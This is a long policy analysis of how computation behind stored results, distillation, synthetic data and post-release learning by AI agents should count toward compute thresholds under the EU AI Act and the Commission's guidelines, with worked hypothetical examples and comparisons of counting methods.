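The lower price doesn't prove that GPT-5 did less computation. Anthropic charges five times as much for an output token as for an input token on Claude Fable 5.2, although each takes about 2N FLOP. A model that processes a long guide and then generates slightly fewer reasoning tokens can therefore be cheaper to use while doing more computation.

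In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) counted tokens as well as money. They condensed attempts at 93,000 mathematics problems into short cards, each describing a method or a mistake to avoid, and gave the model one card with each new problem. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8 Pro wrote an average of 1,411 tokens instead of 3,453, a reduction of 59 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy. Three other models wrote about 20 per cent less. The savings were less consistent in programming, where gpt-oss-120b wrote slightly more with the cards than without. *Retrieval-of-Thought* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2025), which stores and recombines individual reasoning steps, reports up to 40 per cent fewer output tokens. In all these systems, a meter counts the notes as ordinary input and does not show how much computation went into writing them.

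A system can also do the work before anyone has asked a question. *Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) splits mathematics problems into a background and a question. In one problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last counter wins. From this background alone, an idle model can work out which stack sizes let Bob guarantee a win. The question, which comes later, is how many such stack sizes there are up to 2,024. By then the model may have done most of the reasoning.

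Models that prepared before the question arrived needed about a fifth as much computation afterwards to reach the same accuracy. More thorough preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 per cent on one set of problems and 18 per cent on another. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. On a test based on real software changes, it saved less, at most about a third of the tokens, and models with a large token budget for answering could do better without it.

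When ten questions shared a background, the average cost per question fell by a factor of up to 2.5. But Lin and colleagues priced each token after the question at ten times a token before it, because quick answers are more expensive to provide. A count in FLOP doesn't weight tokens this way, so it can rise while the cost falls. In a hypothetical case, preparation takes 20,000 tokens and shortens each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. Ten questions then take 22,000 tokens instead of 10,000, but at the tenfold price the cost still falls by a factor of 2.5. The total number of tokens only breaks even at 25 questions.

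Computation done in advance is hard to count by task, because there is no task to assign it to when it happens. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell a simple version of this. A developer sends a prompt ahead of time and gets no answer, but the prompt's keys and values are then ready when a user arrives.

### Three ways to count a stored result

A marginal count includes only the new computation done when a task uses a stored result. An inherited count adds all the computation that produced the result to every task that uses it. An amortised count divides that computation among the tasks that use it. Anthropic's rate limits work like a marginal count, and OpenAI's are closer to an inherited one.

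In a hypothetical example, an agent uses 10^21 FLOP to search for a good catalyst for a chemical reaction. Later, 1,000 tasks use the result, and each takes another 10^15 FLOP. The total is 1.001 × 10^21 FLOP. The table shows what each method gives and which work would exceed a limit of 10^20 FLOP per task.

| Count | Each later task | All 1,000 later tasks | Work above 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
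| Marginal | 10^15 | 10^18 | The search only |
| Inherited | About 10^21 | About 10^24 | The search and all 1,000 tasks |
| Amortised | About 10^18 | About 10^21 | The first ten tasks, until there is an eleventh |

The marginal count is the only one that a meter can produce immediately, because it needs no history or forecast. The total is correct as long as the search counts as a separate task. At 10^21 FLOP, the search exceeds the limit by itself, so the rule applies to it, and a regulator can examine it before anyone uses the result.

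However, the marginal count leaves out earlier computation that made a system more capable. GPT-5 with the guides from Arabzadeh and colleagues is more capable than GPT-5 alone, but the count for each question doesn't include the work on the 59,000 problems behind the guides. An operator can also split work to stay under the limit. Twenty searches of 5 × 10^19 FLOP, each starting from the notes of the one before, add up to the same 10^21 FLOP, but none of them crosses the limit. The two-day materials project described earlier has this form. A rule that groups work by its goal would count such searches together, but it wouldn't cover the reuse of a result from work with a different goal, such as the Euler solution.

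The inherited count closes both gaps. Its supporters could argue that someone who holds the result of a 10^21 FLOP search is in the same position as someone who has just finished one, so a rule about capability should treat them alike. Splitting the work no longer lowers the final total, because each part's count includes the compute used in the parts before it.

However, this method counts the same work many times. The 1,000 tasks appear to have used 10^24 FLOP, about a thousand times what the chips actually performed. A regulator who only checks tasks one by one might not mind the false total, but would still receive 1,000 extra reports about a single search, most of them on routine uses.

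The error compounds when results build on other results. Suppose an agent does 10^18 FLOP of new work every day and reads its notes from all the earlier days, adding each of those days' full counts to the new day's count. The count then doubles daily. On the thirtieth day it reaches 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than California's threshold for training a frontier model, although the agent has done only 3 × 10^19 FLOP since it started. To prevent this, the rule would have to count each piece of earlier work only once per task, which requires a complete record of which results were used to produce others.

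It is also unclear how much of the work behind a large library should count towards a task that uses it. In the mathematics experiment by Zhao and colleagues, each problem used one card out of 93,000. The work behind the whole library is about 93,000 times the work behind an average card. There is some reason to count all of it, because the size of the library affected accuracy. On a test of 500 problems, gpt-oss-120b got 90.6 per cent right without any cards, 85.2 per cent with a library of 2,500 and 91.2 per cent with the full library.

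The amount of computation behind a store also doesn't show how much the store helps. Arabzadeh and colleagues had three models solve the same 59,000 problems and gave the raw reasoning to GPT-5. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 83.8 with no help, 84.8 with reasoning from the older Google model and 52.0 with reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. A count that included the computation behind the stored reasoning would rise in both cases, even though the reasoning from gpt-oss-120b lowered GPT-5's score by 31.8 points.

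An amortised count spreads the earlier work over the tasks that use it, as companies spread a machine's purchase price over its years of use. This keeps the total correct and still links each task to the earlier work. The method works well when the number of uses is fixed in advance, as in the experiment with ten questions per background.

Usually nobody knows in advance how many times a stored result will be used. When the first of the 1,000 tasks runs, its count is 10^21 FLOP. The count drops to 10^20 by the tenth use and to 10^18 by the thousandth, so a task that the operator had to report at first may later be well below the limit. An operator could forecast the number of uses, but it would have an incentive to forecast high. It could also meet a high forecast by adding trivial tasks. Running 999 of them at 10^15 FLOP each would take only about a thousandth as much computation as the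 search did, and would cut the count for the one task that matters from 10^21 to 10^18. For some dangers the count also moves in the wrong direction, because it falls as more people use a harmful result.

The marginal count is therefore the strongest candidate for a reporting rule, because the other two need information that a meter doesn't have. To cover its main weakness, a regulator could separately ask whether a task used any stored result that took more than a set amount of computation to produce. The answer would serve as a warning sign and wouldn't count toward any total. But operators can answer only if they know where their stored results came from.

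### Results of unknown origin

Osogami warned that an agent may reuse a result without knowing where it came from, and the way developers connect agents makes this likely. Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets agents from different makers exchange tasks and results. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that the protocol treats agents as opaque, so they can work together without revealing their memory, internal logic or tools. IBM presents this as an advantage because it protects private data and trade secrets.

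A result also doesn't show how much computation produced it. In a hypothetical case, a drug company's agent asks another company's agent for a protein that attaches to a certain virus, and gets back a sequence 300 tokens long. The first agent's model has 100 billion active parameters, so it needs 6 × 10^13 FLOP to read the sequence. The second agent may have looked the sequence up in a database or used 10^21 FLOP to design it, and the message would be the same. The drug company can't work out an inherited count unless the other company discloses a figure that it may regard as a trade secret or may never have recorded.

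Records are often poor even within one company. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, finds that long-term memory systems often give little help in working out where an item came from, whether it is still valid or how it affected later actions. The survey recommends storing with each item its source, when it was written, how it has changed and a log of later uses. An amortised count would need that log. The survey does not list the computation spent on the item, but a system that measured it could easily store it too.

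Tools for keeping such records exist. *PROV-AGENT* (2025), from researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, describes an open-source system that extends a web standard for recording the origin of data. The system records agents' interactions in near real time and links them to the rest of a scientific workflow, including work spread over local devices, cloud services and supercomputers. The researchers built it to trace mistakes, which spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. A regulator could use the same records to trace computation, but only among operators who install the system, and only until somebody copies a result into an email or onto a web page.

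A rule therefore needs a default for results that come without a record of the computation behind them. If the rule assumes they took no computation, operators gain by not keeping records. If it assumes they took a lot, almost any web search could become reportable, since any page may contain text that a model wrote.

### How long a result should carry its computation

The Navier–Stokes proof is now public. At the model size assumed earlier, finding it took at least 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. A student who asks a chatbot to explain one step of it might use 10^15 FLOP. An inherited count would add the compute for the proof to the student's question, which would put the question over the imaginary limit of 10^22 FLOP. Every later task that builds on the proof would also exceed the limit.

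A student who learns calculus from a textbook in a year relies on centuries of work by others, but nobody adds those centuries to the student's hours. Zhao and colleagues justify their cards with a similar comparison, saying that experts recall methods they have learned and seldom derive everything again. The comparison supports a marginal count, at least for results that are open to all. A threshold is meant to pick out unusually capable systems, and access to a proof that everyone can read doesn't make a system unusual.

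The comparison has limits, because a reader takes months to absorb a textbook, while an operator can put a stored result into the prompts of 10,000 agents at once. Much of what operators store is also private, so a company with its own library of solved problems has an advantage that rivals can't get from published work. A regulator could count the computation behind a result toward later runs that use it only while the owner keeps the result private. The European Commission also treats public data differently when developers train models on stored outputs. But under that rule, an operator could publish a dangerous result and remove its computation from the count for everyone who uses it, even though publication increases the danger. Governments restrict designs for nuclear weapons because of what a reader could do with them, regardless of how much work they took. It makes more sense to judge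 published results in the same way than by the computation that produced them.

Programs are harder to deal with than proofs. Suppose an agent uses 10^21 FLOP to write a program that finds security flaws in other software. Anyone with a copy can run it on a laptop without an AI model. Running it involves no inference, so the marginal count is zero, and so is the inherited count unless the rule extends to ordinary software. A rule based on inference compute could cover the agent's work on the program, but not what people do with it afterwards.

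## Stored outputs that become training data

Under existing European law, when a developer trains a model on text that an earlier model wrote, the computation used to produce that text can count toward the new model's total. The officials who wrote this rule had to decide how far back the count should go and when it should stop. Anyone writing a rule for stored notes and answers would have to settle the same points.

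### What the European Commission counts

Under *Recital 111* of the EU's AI Act (reproduced on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk), cumulative training compute includes the compute a developer uses before deployment on work "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (data produced by a model). Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide the interpretation of an EU law.

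The details are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, released on 18 July 2025. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August 2026 it has been able to impose fines.

As a general rule, a developer should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. The annex then lists particular cases.

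| Computation | Must the developer count it? | Reason the Commission gives |
|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples | The developer needed all the samples to get the ones it kept |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges into the new model or uses as its starting point | Yes | None |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Nobody may be able to tell it from other public data |
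| Evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | No | They don't make the model more capable |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through lessons that people learn |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | None |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No | None |
| Repeating intermediate calculations (activations) | No | None, except that the purpose is to save memory |

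All of this concerns the 10^25 threshold. For models below it, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, so generating synthetic data adds nothing to their training compute.

In the Commission's example of the rule on discarded samples, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and all 100 count. This matters because generating data can take more computation than training on it. A model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP to generate a token, and training a new model of the same size on that token takes about 6N. If the developer keeps one token in ten, each kept token took about 20N FLOP to produce, more than three times the computation needed to train on it. Generation takes more computation than training whenever the developer keeps fewer than one token in three. If a model with 100 billion parameters generated 10 trillion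 tokens and the developer kept one trillion, generation would take about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. A rule that ignored discarded samples would miss 90 per cent of that computation.

A developer who buys data from another company may not know how many samples the seller threw away. The AI Office's draft *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* (2025) allowed reasonable estimates where exact information was impractical to obtain. The final annex is broader and lets developers use any method if they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure they report. A developer who reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

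### A test based on the model's parameters

In a study for the Joint Research Centre published the same year, Erben and colleagues start from a narrower principle. They count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They exclude any other computation, however much it helped.

Erben and colleagues apply the test to AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself. During training, the program used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 FLOP to train the network on that move. They describe the gap as two orders of magnitude, but by their figures it is a factor of 540, which is closer to three. A count that left out the search would miss 99.8 per cent of the computation. They count the search because it relied on the network as it stood at that moment, and the resulting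 positions would have been much less useful for training a different network.

Their other, harder case is Tülu 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained partly with direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The developer collects answers to prompts from outside models and from the model it is about to train. Another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, grades the answers, and the developer pairs good ones with bad ones. The developer then runs the starting version of its own model on every pair to record how likely that version was to write each answer. Training compares the changing model with this record.

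Erben and colleagues count the computation behind stored outputs only if other developers couldn't reuse those outputs. They therefore leave out the computation behind the prompts, answers, grades and pairs, which another developer could use to train a different model. They count the computation behind the recorded probabilities because these describe one particular model and are useless for any other. Recording these probabilities and training on the pairs took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly an 80,000th of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP behind the original model. The model's average benchmark score rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

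The case also shows a weakness in the test. Some of the answers came from the model that the developer was about to train, so they depended on that model's state and should count under the test's wording. Erben and colleagues exclude them because others can use them. Dependence on the model and usefulness to others therefore lead to different results here, whereas they led to the same result for AlphaGo Zero, because its search results depended on the model and had little value elsewhere.

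Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. They base this figure on measurement error. For 23 models, estimates from chip use and estimates from model size differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the two reduces the error to about 18 per cent, which they round up to 20. They argue that anything smaller can't be distinguished from measurement error, and that thresholds are set in factors of ten.

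That is reasonable only when the total is far from the threshold. A developer who used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and left out 19 per cent would report 9.7 × 10^24 and avoid the EU's duties. The Commission's 30 per cent margin is wider, but it allows for uncertainty about the total and doesn't let developers leave out computation they know about.

### Where the study and the guidelines disagree

The Commission disagrees with Erben and colleagues mainly about private data that other models could use. OpenAI reportedly trained o3 partly on the output of many runs of o1. Correct solutions to mathematical problems are useful to any model, so Erben and colleagues would not count the computation used to produce them. The Commission would count it if the solutions weren't public.

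Erben and colleagues give practical reasons for their position. UltraFeedback, a well-known collection of preference data, drew on 17 models, and many of their makers have never disclosed how much computation the models use. The text of a data set also doesn't show whether each example was the best of 10 attempts or the best of 100. Erben and colleagues also argue that a company that generates its own data shouldn't have a higher count than one that buys the same data. They admit that their position is in tension with recital 111, which explicitly lists synthetic data generation.

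The Commission's position is stronger. The practical objections mostly concern data from outside the company, and a company that generates its own data knows what it ran. The fairness objection is also weak under the guidelines, because the rule on private data makes no exception for data the developer bought. A threshold meant to approximate capability should include the computation that made a model capable, whether or not a rival could have used the same data.

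Erben and colleagues also differ from the Commission on models built from other models. They consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, that a developer combines into a mixture of experts, a model that activates only some of its parts for each token. They would count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, because they doubt that combining models creates new abilities, though they acknowledge that a developer could exploit this approach. The Commission counts the training behind all the parameters that go into the new model, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

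The Commission is more lenient on auxiliary models than Erben and colleagues. Some systems train two networks against each other so that each improves the other. Erben and colleagues would count the training of both, whereas the Commission excludes auxiliary models and makes no exception for this case.

### The teacher that nobody counts

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes it as an efficient way to move abilities from a large "teacher" to a small "student" with little loss. The Commission calls the teacher the "parent model" and doesn't require the student's developer to count the teacher's training.

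In a hypothetical example, a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold. The teacher has 200 billion active parameters and generates a trillion tokens of private training data, which takes 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then uses 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a student model with 20 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including that trillion. The student's total, including the compute used to generate the data, is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. This is less than a quarter of the threshold, although some of the student's ability comes from a teacher far above the threshold.

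Pistillo and Villalobos described this loophole a few months before the guidelines appeared. In one version, the developer trains a teacher above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. They add that whether this works depends heavily on how thoroughly regulators verify compute reports and look for unreleased models. They suggest covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models. The factor of ten comes mainly from differences in model size and from experiments with reinforcement learning. Their chart for language models shows the best distilled models matching ordinary ones with 60 per cent less computation, a 2.5-fold reduction. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore overcorrect for language models, and the rule based on the teacher is easier to defend.

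Whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally is disputed. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which it does, and tests them against several exceptions, including one for scientific research. If one of those readings is right, separate duties apply to the teacher model and the gap is smaller. The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, whatever its count.

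Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues more broadly that distillation, synthetic data, reward models and training in reasoning can use a lot of compute but are often missing from the rules. This omission mattered less when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute. The guidelines partly address this by including private synthetic data and training in reasoning, but they leave out the training of teacher and reward models.

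### A loop of inference and training

Distillation becomes more powerful when a developer repeats it. In the essay for Forethought, Ord describes a cycle in which the developer first runs a model with a large amount of inference, so that it gives better answers than it could give quickly. The developer then trains a new model to produce those better answers without the long reasoning. The next round starts with this stronger model. Researchers call this process iterated distillation and amplification.

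AlphaGo Zero worked this way, playing 25,000 games in each round and calling the network thousands of times in each search. Within 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games.

Most language tasks lack the exact rules and clear winner that Go has. Ord writes that the cycle could fail for language models by levelling off early, needing ever larger models, or taking too many rounds. Ord expects it to work best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

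Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of such a loop in public data. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that makes the best use of their training compute, and developers train them on correspondingly more text. Smaller models can write training data with less computation. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has also fallen, by a median factor of 73 a year. That estimate is unstable, since a weighted average gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 without one outlying group.

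These trends show that a loop has become cheaper to run. As Ruiloba Portilla says, they can't show that any company runs one. Companies have an ordinary reason to make models small and cheap, since they serve hundreds of millions of customers. Better chips also lower prices, so the fall in price doesn't measure the fall in FLOP. To the extent that smaller models explain the trend, each page of synthetic data takes less computation to produce, and that computation makes up a smaller share of the total that the Commission counts.

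The guidelines would treat two versions of the loop differently. Suppose a developer trains a first model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In each of four rounds, it then uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private data and another 10^24 to train the same model further. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. A second developer starts with the same amount of training but trains a new model from scratch in each of the four rounds, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP for training and 10^24 to generate data with the previous model. Each new model's count is only 4 × 10^24, because the previous model's training is exempt. Even if the Commission also counted the data from earlier rounds, the last model's count would be only 7 × 10^24, although the second developer has used 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than the first.

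### Applying these rules to reuse without training

Some of the Commission's choices would also work for inference. If discarded samples count because the developer needed them to find the good ones, then when an operator starts 100 agents on one problem and keeps the best answer, the other 99 agents should count too. This supports counting by task.

During training, a computer needs intermediate results again when it corrects the parameters, and it may recalculate them instead of storing them. The Commission doesn't require the developer to count these repeated calculations. By the same logic, a session that processes its early text 50 times should count the same as one that reads that text from a cache. The hypothetical session described earlier would count as 2.0 × 10^15 FLOP in both cases, although without caching the chips perform 5.2 × 10^16. The count would no longer depend on whether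 a user came back within five minutes, but it would understate the chips' work when the text isn't cached.

The Commission also limits how far back a count goes. For private synthetic data, it includes the computation that generated the data, but not the training of the model that wrote it. A similar limit would stop the runaway growth in the earlier example, where an agent did 10^18 FLOP of new work a day and its inherited count doubled daily. If each note carried only the new computation that directly produced it, the count on the thirtieth day would equal the agent's total work, 3 × 10^19 FLOP. But an agent that rewrote all its notes into one summary every evening would inherit only the previous day's work, so its count would never exceed 2 × 10^18 FLOP.

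The test from Erben and colleagues works badly for stored outputs. It would count the computation behind a prompt cache, because only one model can use the keys and values stored there. It would leave out the computation behind research notes in plain English, because any model can use them. It should do the reverse, since a prompt cache only saves a model from processing a text again, while notes can hold the results of an enormous search.

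A more basic difficulty is that the training rules assign computation to a model. A developer trains a model on a chosen data set, and the model has a single computation total that a regulator needs to check only once. But a stored note may feed thousands of tasks, each with its own count. The AI Office's draft expressly excluded techniques that improve a model's capabilities "at inference time", such as scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools or memory). The final list of exclusions doesn't mention these techniques, but the recital covers only work done before deployment.

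Whether the computation behind a stored text counts depends on how a company uses the text. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on the guides that Arabzadeh and colleagues gave it, and had kept them private, the computation used to produce them would count toward GPT-5's total. Because GPT-5 only read the guides with each question, that computation doesn't count. A company near the threshold could therefore move some of its model's knowledge from the parameters into a library of stored text.

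### Whether publication should end the count

The AI Office's draft of the rules on what to count did not exempt public synthetic data. The Commission added the exemption because a developer that collects text from the web can't reliably tell which pages a model wrote, let alone how much computation went into them. The exemption doesn't imply that such text is harmless or that it adds nothing to a model.

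That reason holds for data that a developer finds, but not for data it generated, since a company knows what its own models produced. The annex doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, a company might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10^24 to generate its training data. If the data stays private, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the model is presumed to pose a systemic risk. If the company puts the data on a public website, the total for the same model falls to 8 × 10^24 and the presumption no longer applies.

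Competition limits the abuse, because publishing good training data gives it to rivals. But a company might publish in an obscure place, or release data that it no longer needs to keep secret. The annex doesn't state when the data must become public or for how long. A better rule would exempt public data only if someone unconnected with the developer generated it. This would keep the exemption where the Commission's reason for it applies and remove the incentive to publish data to avoid the threshold.

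The same distinction works for results that agents reuse without training. An operator that keeps records can know how much computation went into answers its own agents produced, even after publishing them. It usually can't know this for other answers its agents find on the web. A regulator could therefore ask operators only about the computation behind their own earlier work, published or not.

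## Agents that go on learning after release

The European rules on stored outputs work best when a developer finishes a model, adds up the computation and then releases it. An agent that keeps learning after release is never finished. It can be more capable in March than in January, and some of the computation that improved it may also have served its customers.

Agents can learn in at least four ways, which differ in where the learning is stored. The table compares them with three phrases from European texts. Recital 111 of the AI Act covers work done "prior to deployment". The European Commission's guidelines cover all computation that "contributed or will contribute" to the model's capabilities, and in particular any that contributes directly to parameter updates.

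| How the agent learns | Parameter updates? | Prior to deployment? | Contributes to the model's capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fine-tunes its model on its own successful searches | Yes, though the search itself updates nothing | Only if each new version counts as a new deployment | Yes |
| It adjusts its parameters while answering | Yes | No | Only if the provider keeps the changes |
| It writes notes or programs for later use | No | No | It improves the agent, but the model alone stays the same |
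| The provider retrains it on records of its use | Yes, though the recorded use updates nothing | Only if each new version counts as a new deployment | Yes |

### Whether release ends the count

The Commission reads the Act as counting compute used to develop a model after release, although the recital, read literally, stops the count on the day of release and leaves out anything an agent learns afterwards. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to develop the model, before or after it goes on sale. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute "throughout the model's entire lifecycle" in case the total crosses it, which implies that the total can keep growing after release.

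The recital and the Commission's guidelines are consistent if every update counts as a new deployment. Work on the June version then happens before that version is deployed, even though customers have used the model since January. This is a natural way to describe a monthly update, but a model that changes with every answer would have thousands of deployments a day, and the restriction to work done before deployment would no longer exclude anything. A provider could challenge the Commission's reading in court, since the recital is part of the Act and the guidelines aren't binding.

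The guidelines also treat development by the provider or on its behalf differently from modification by another company. An agent that learns on the provider's servers therefore adds to the provider's total, even if no employee chose the update. If a customer downloads the model and lets it learn on the customer's own machines, the rules for modification apply.

Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. Because the Commission treats a provider's later updates as part of the same model, an old model keeps the 2027 deadline even if its provider goes on improving it.

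### Searches that become habits

Osogami describes the first kind of learning using psychology's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The slow system works out a plan, and the fast system learns to repeat it.

In a hypothetical case, a model with 100 billion parameters considers 100 possible plans of 5,000 tokens each, which takes 10^17 FLOP. It then trains on the best plan, which takes 3 × 10^15 FLOP. The search takes 97 per cent of the computation and the update 3 per cent. Afterwards the model can write a plan of this kind directly, using 10^15 FLOP, a hundredth of what the search took. In practice a model needs many examples to learn something reliably, but these proportions stay the same if it searches for plans for a thousand problems and trains on the best plan for each.

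Osogami adds that the agent can then use its slow thinking for harder problems, because it no longer has to plan the steps it has learned. The earlier objection that computation per task falls as such an agent improves holds for familiar tasks, but on its hardest tasks the agent may use as much computation as before and achieve more.

Osogami gives no measured gain for an agent of this kind, but Erben and colleagues cite 2023 experiments that measured gains from fine-tuning on model-written text. The experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent after fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of its original training compute. Even a model with 125 million parameters reached 63 per cent. Previously, models had needed about 34 billion parameters to reach 80 per cent. These results show that an update can use far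 less compute than the original training and still greatly improve performance on a particular task. They cover a narrow skill, however, and Erben and colleagues note that small models still lack the flexibility of large ones across subjects.

The update itself counts under any rule that keeps counting after release. It is less clear whether the search counts. Under the test Erben and colleagues propose, it counts if its results are useful only to this model, as in AlphaGo Zero. The Commission would count it as long as the resulting training data stays private.

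### Changes that may last for one answer

Some systems train briefly before they answer, which researchers call test-time training. The model adjusts its parameters using worked examples from the prompt or practice material it writes itself. After the answer, the provider can discard the changes or keep them.

Suppose the same hypothetical model trains on 20,000 tokens before each 1,000-token answer. The training takes 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, sixty times as much as the answer. At a million answers a day, the training takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP daily. If the developer used 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train the model before release, and all the later training counted, the total would pass the European threshold in under three months. But if the provider restores the original parameters after every answer, the model would still be identical to the released one when the total passed the threshold.

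A rule that refers only to "parameter updates" therefore gives the wrong result. Erben and colleagues word their rule more carefully. They count updates to the parameters of the final deployed model and tell developers to leave out discarded branches of training. A temporary update resembles a discarded branch, so it makes more sense to count it with the request or task it served and add only lasting updates to the model's total. A regulator who looks only at that total would then miss the temporary updates, however much they improve individual answers.

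A provider could also keep separate changes for each customer. It would then run thousands of slightly different models, and the total would depend on whether they count as one model.

### Memory that leaves the parameters alone

An agent can also learn by writing things down. After a job, it saves a note about what worked, or a small program it can run again, and on later jobs it looks up whatever seems relevant. Its parameters stay as they were at release.

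The libraries of guides and cards described earlier show that this can help, but researchers built them before the tests began. An agent can also build a library itself by adding to it after every job, though its notes may be better or worse than those researchers prepare.

Most existing approaches leave out learning after release, as the AI Office's draft did. Erben and colleagues write that their framework doesn't cover gains from "non-parameter-changing techniques". They are discussing ensembles, in which several models share the work, but the phrase also covers notes an agent keeps.

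Of the three phrases, only the Commission's general rule might cover written memory, depending on what "the model's capabilities" means. Customers use the model and its notes together. If the notes let a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP do what otherwise takes one trained with 2 × 10^25, a threshold that ignores them fails as a filter. However, the provider can delete the notes and have the original model back within minutes. It can also give them to a different model, as happened when GPT-5 used guides based on an older Google model's reasoning, so the computation behind them doesn't belong to any one model. Counting this computation would better serve the threshold's purpose, but excluding it is closer to the wording. To cover written memory, a legislator would have to count by agent rather than by model, and include everything the agent keeps.

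Drawing the line at parameters also treats similar methods of learning differently. A developer can freeze a model's original parameters and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. Like a folder of notes, an adapter can hold lessons from past work, and the developer can remove it at any time. But Erben and colleagues count training with partly frozen parameters, at about four operations per frozen parameter per token, compared with six in ordinary training. If the hypothetical model learned from a billion tokens of experience through an adapter, this would add about 4 × 10^20 FLOP to its total, while learning the same lessons by writing notes would add nothing.

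Providers near a threshold therefore have a reason to prefer notes. This has some benefit for regulators, because inspectors can read notes in a way that nobody can yet read adapters. But an inspector may still struggle to work out what an agent can do with a hundred thousand notes.

### Retraining on records of use

A provider can also save its agents' conversations and work logs, choose the best ones, and fine-tune the next version on them every few weeks. Each round of training has a clear beginning and end. Erben and colleagues say that frequent updates, especially OpenAI's, already make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the provider's updated version is still the same model.

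The records are harder to count. Suppose the hypothetical model writes 100 million answers a day, each 1,000 tokens long, which takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The provider selects the best 1 per cent, which took 6 × 10^21 FLOP to write, and trains on them, which takes another 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. If only the selected answers count, writing them and training on them adds 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP a month, and a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP reaches the threshold in about three and a half years, compared with the second month if all the answers count.

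The Commission counts discarded samples because a developer had to generate them to find the good ones. That reason doesn't apply here, since the provider would have generated the other 99 per cent for its customers anyway. The recital also refers to activities "intended to enhance" the model, which is a poor description of answering customers. Counting only the selected answers is therefore more reasonable. That reading would be weaker for a free service that a provider runs mainly to collect training data.

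### One hundred days or 150 years

These differences in wording can change a legal date by more than a century. In another hypothetical case, a developer releases a model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10^24 FLOP below the European threshold. The model then uses 10^22 FLOP a day on search and learning.

| What counts after release | Added per day | Time until the total passes 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| All search and learning | 10^22 FLOP | 100 days |
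| Only the updates, in the proportions of the planning example | 2.9 × 10^20 FLOP | About 9 years |
| Only the updates, at AlphaGo Zero's ratio of about 540 to 1 | 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP | About 150 years |
| Nothing, because the count ends at release or the agent only writes notes | 0 | Never |

If only updates count, the result depends on the ratio of search to training, which the developer chooses. An agent that searches longer before each update learns from better examples and reaches the threshold later. This rule would be most lenient towards the agents that rely most on search, which training thresholds already miss. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's guidelines point to the 100-day result, provided that the count continues after release and the agent's training data stays private.

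The 100-day figure is also imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 per cent. On a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that margin is 2.7 × 10^24, as much as the agent would use in 270 days. The model could therefore have been over the threshold at release, or it could take about a year of further learning to reach it. A provider should measure the computation after release separately, which is easier than estimating the original training again, and treat the crossing date as a range.

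### When a provider should give notice

The AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. For ordinary training, Erben and colleagues think the best moment is when the provider commits its chips to the main run. By then it has settled the design and tested it at a small scale, but hasn't yet used most of the computation.

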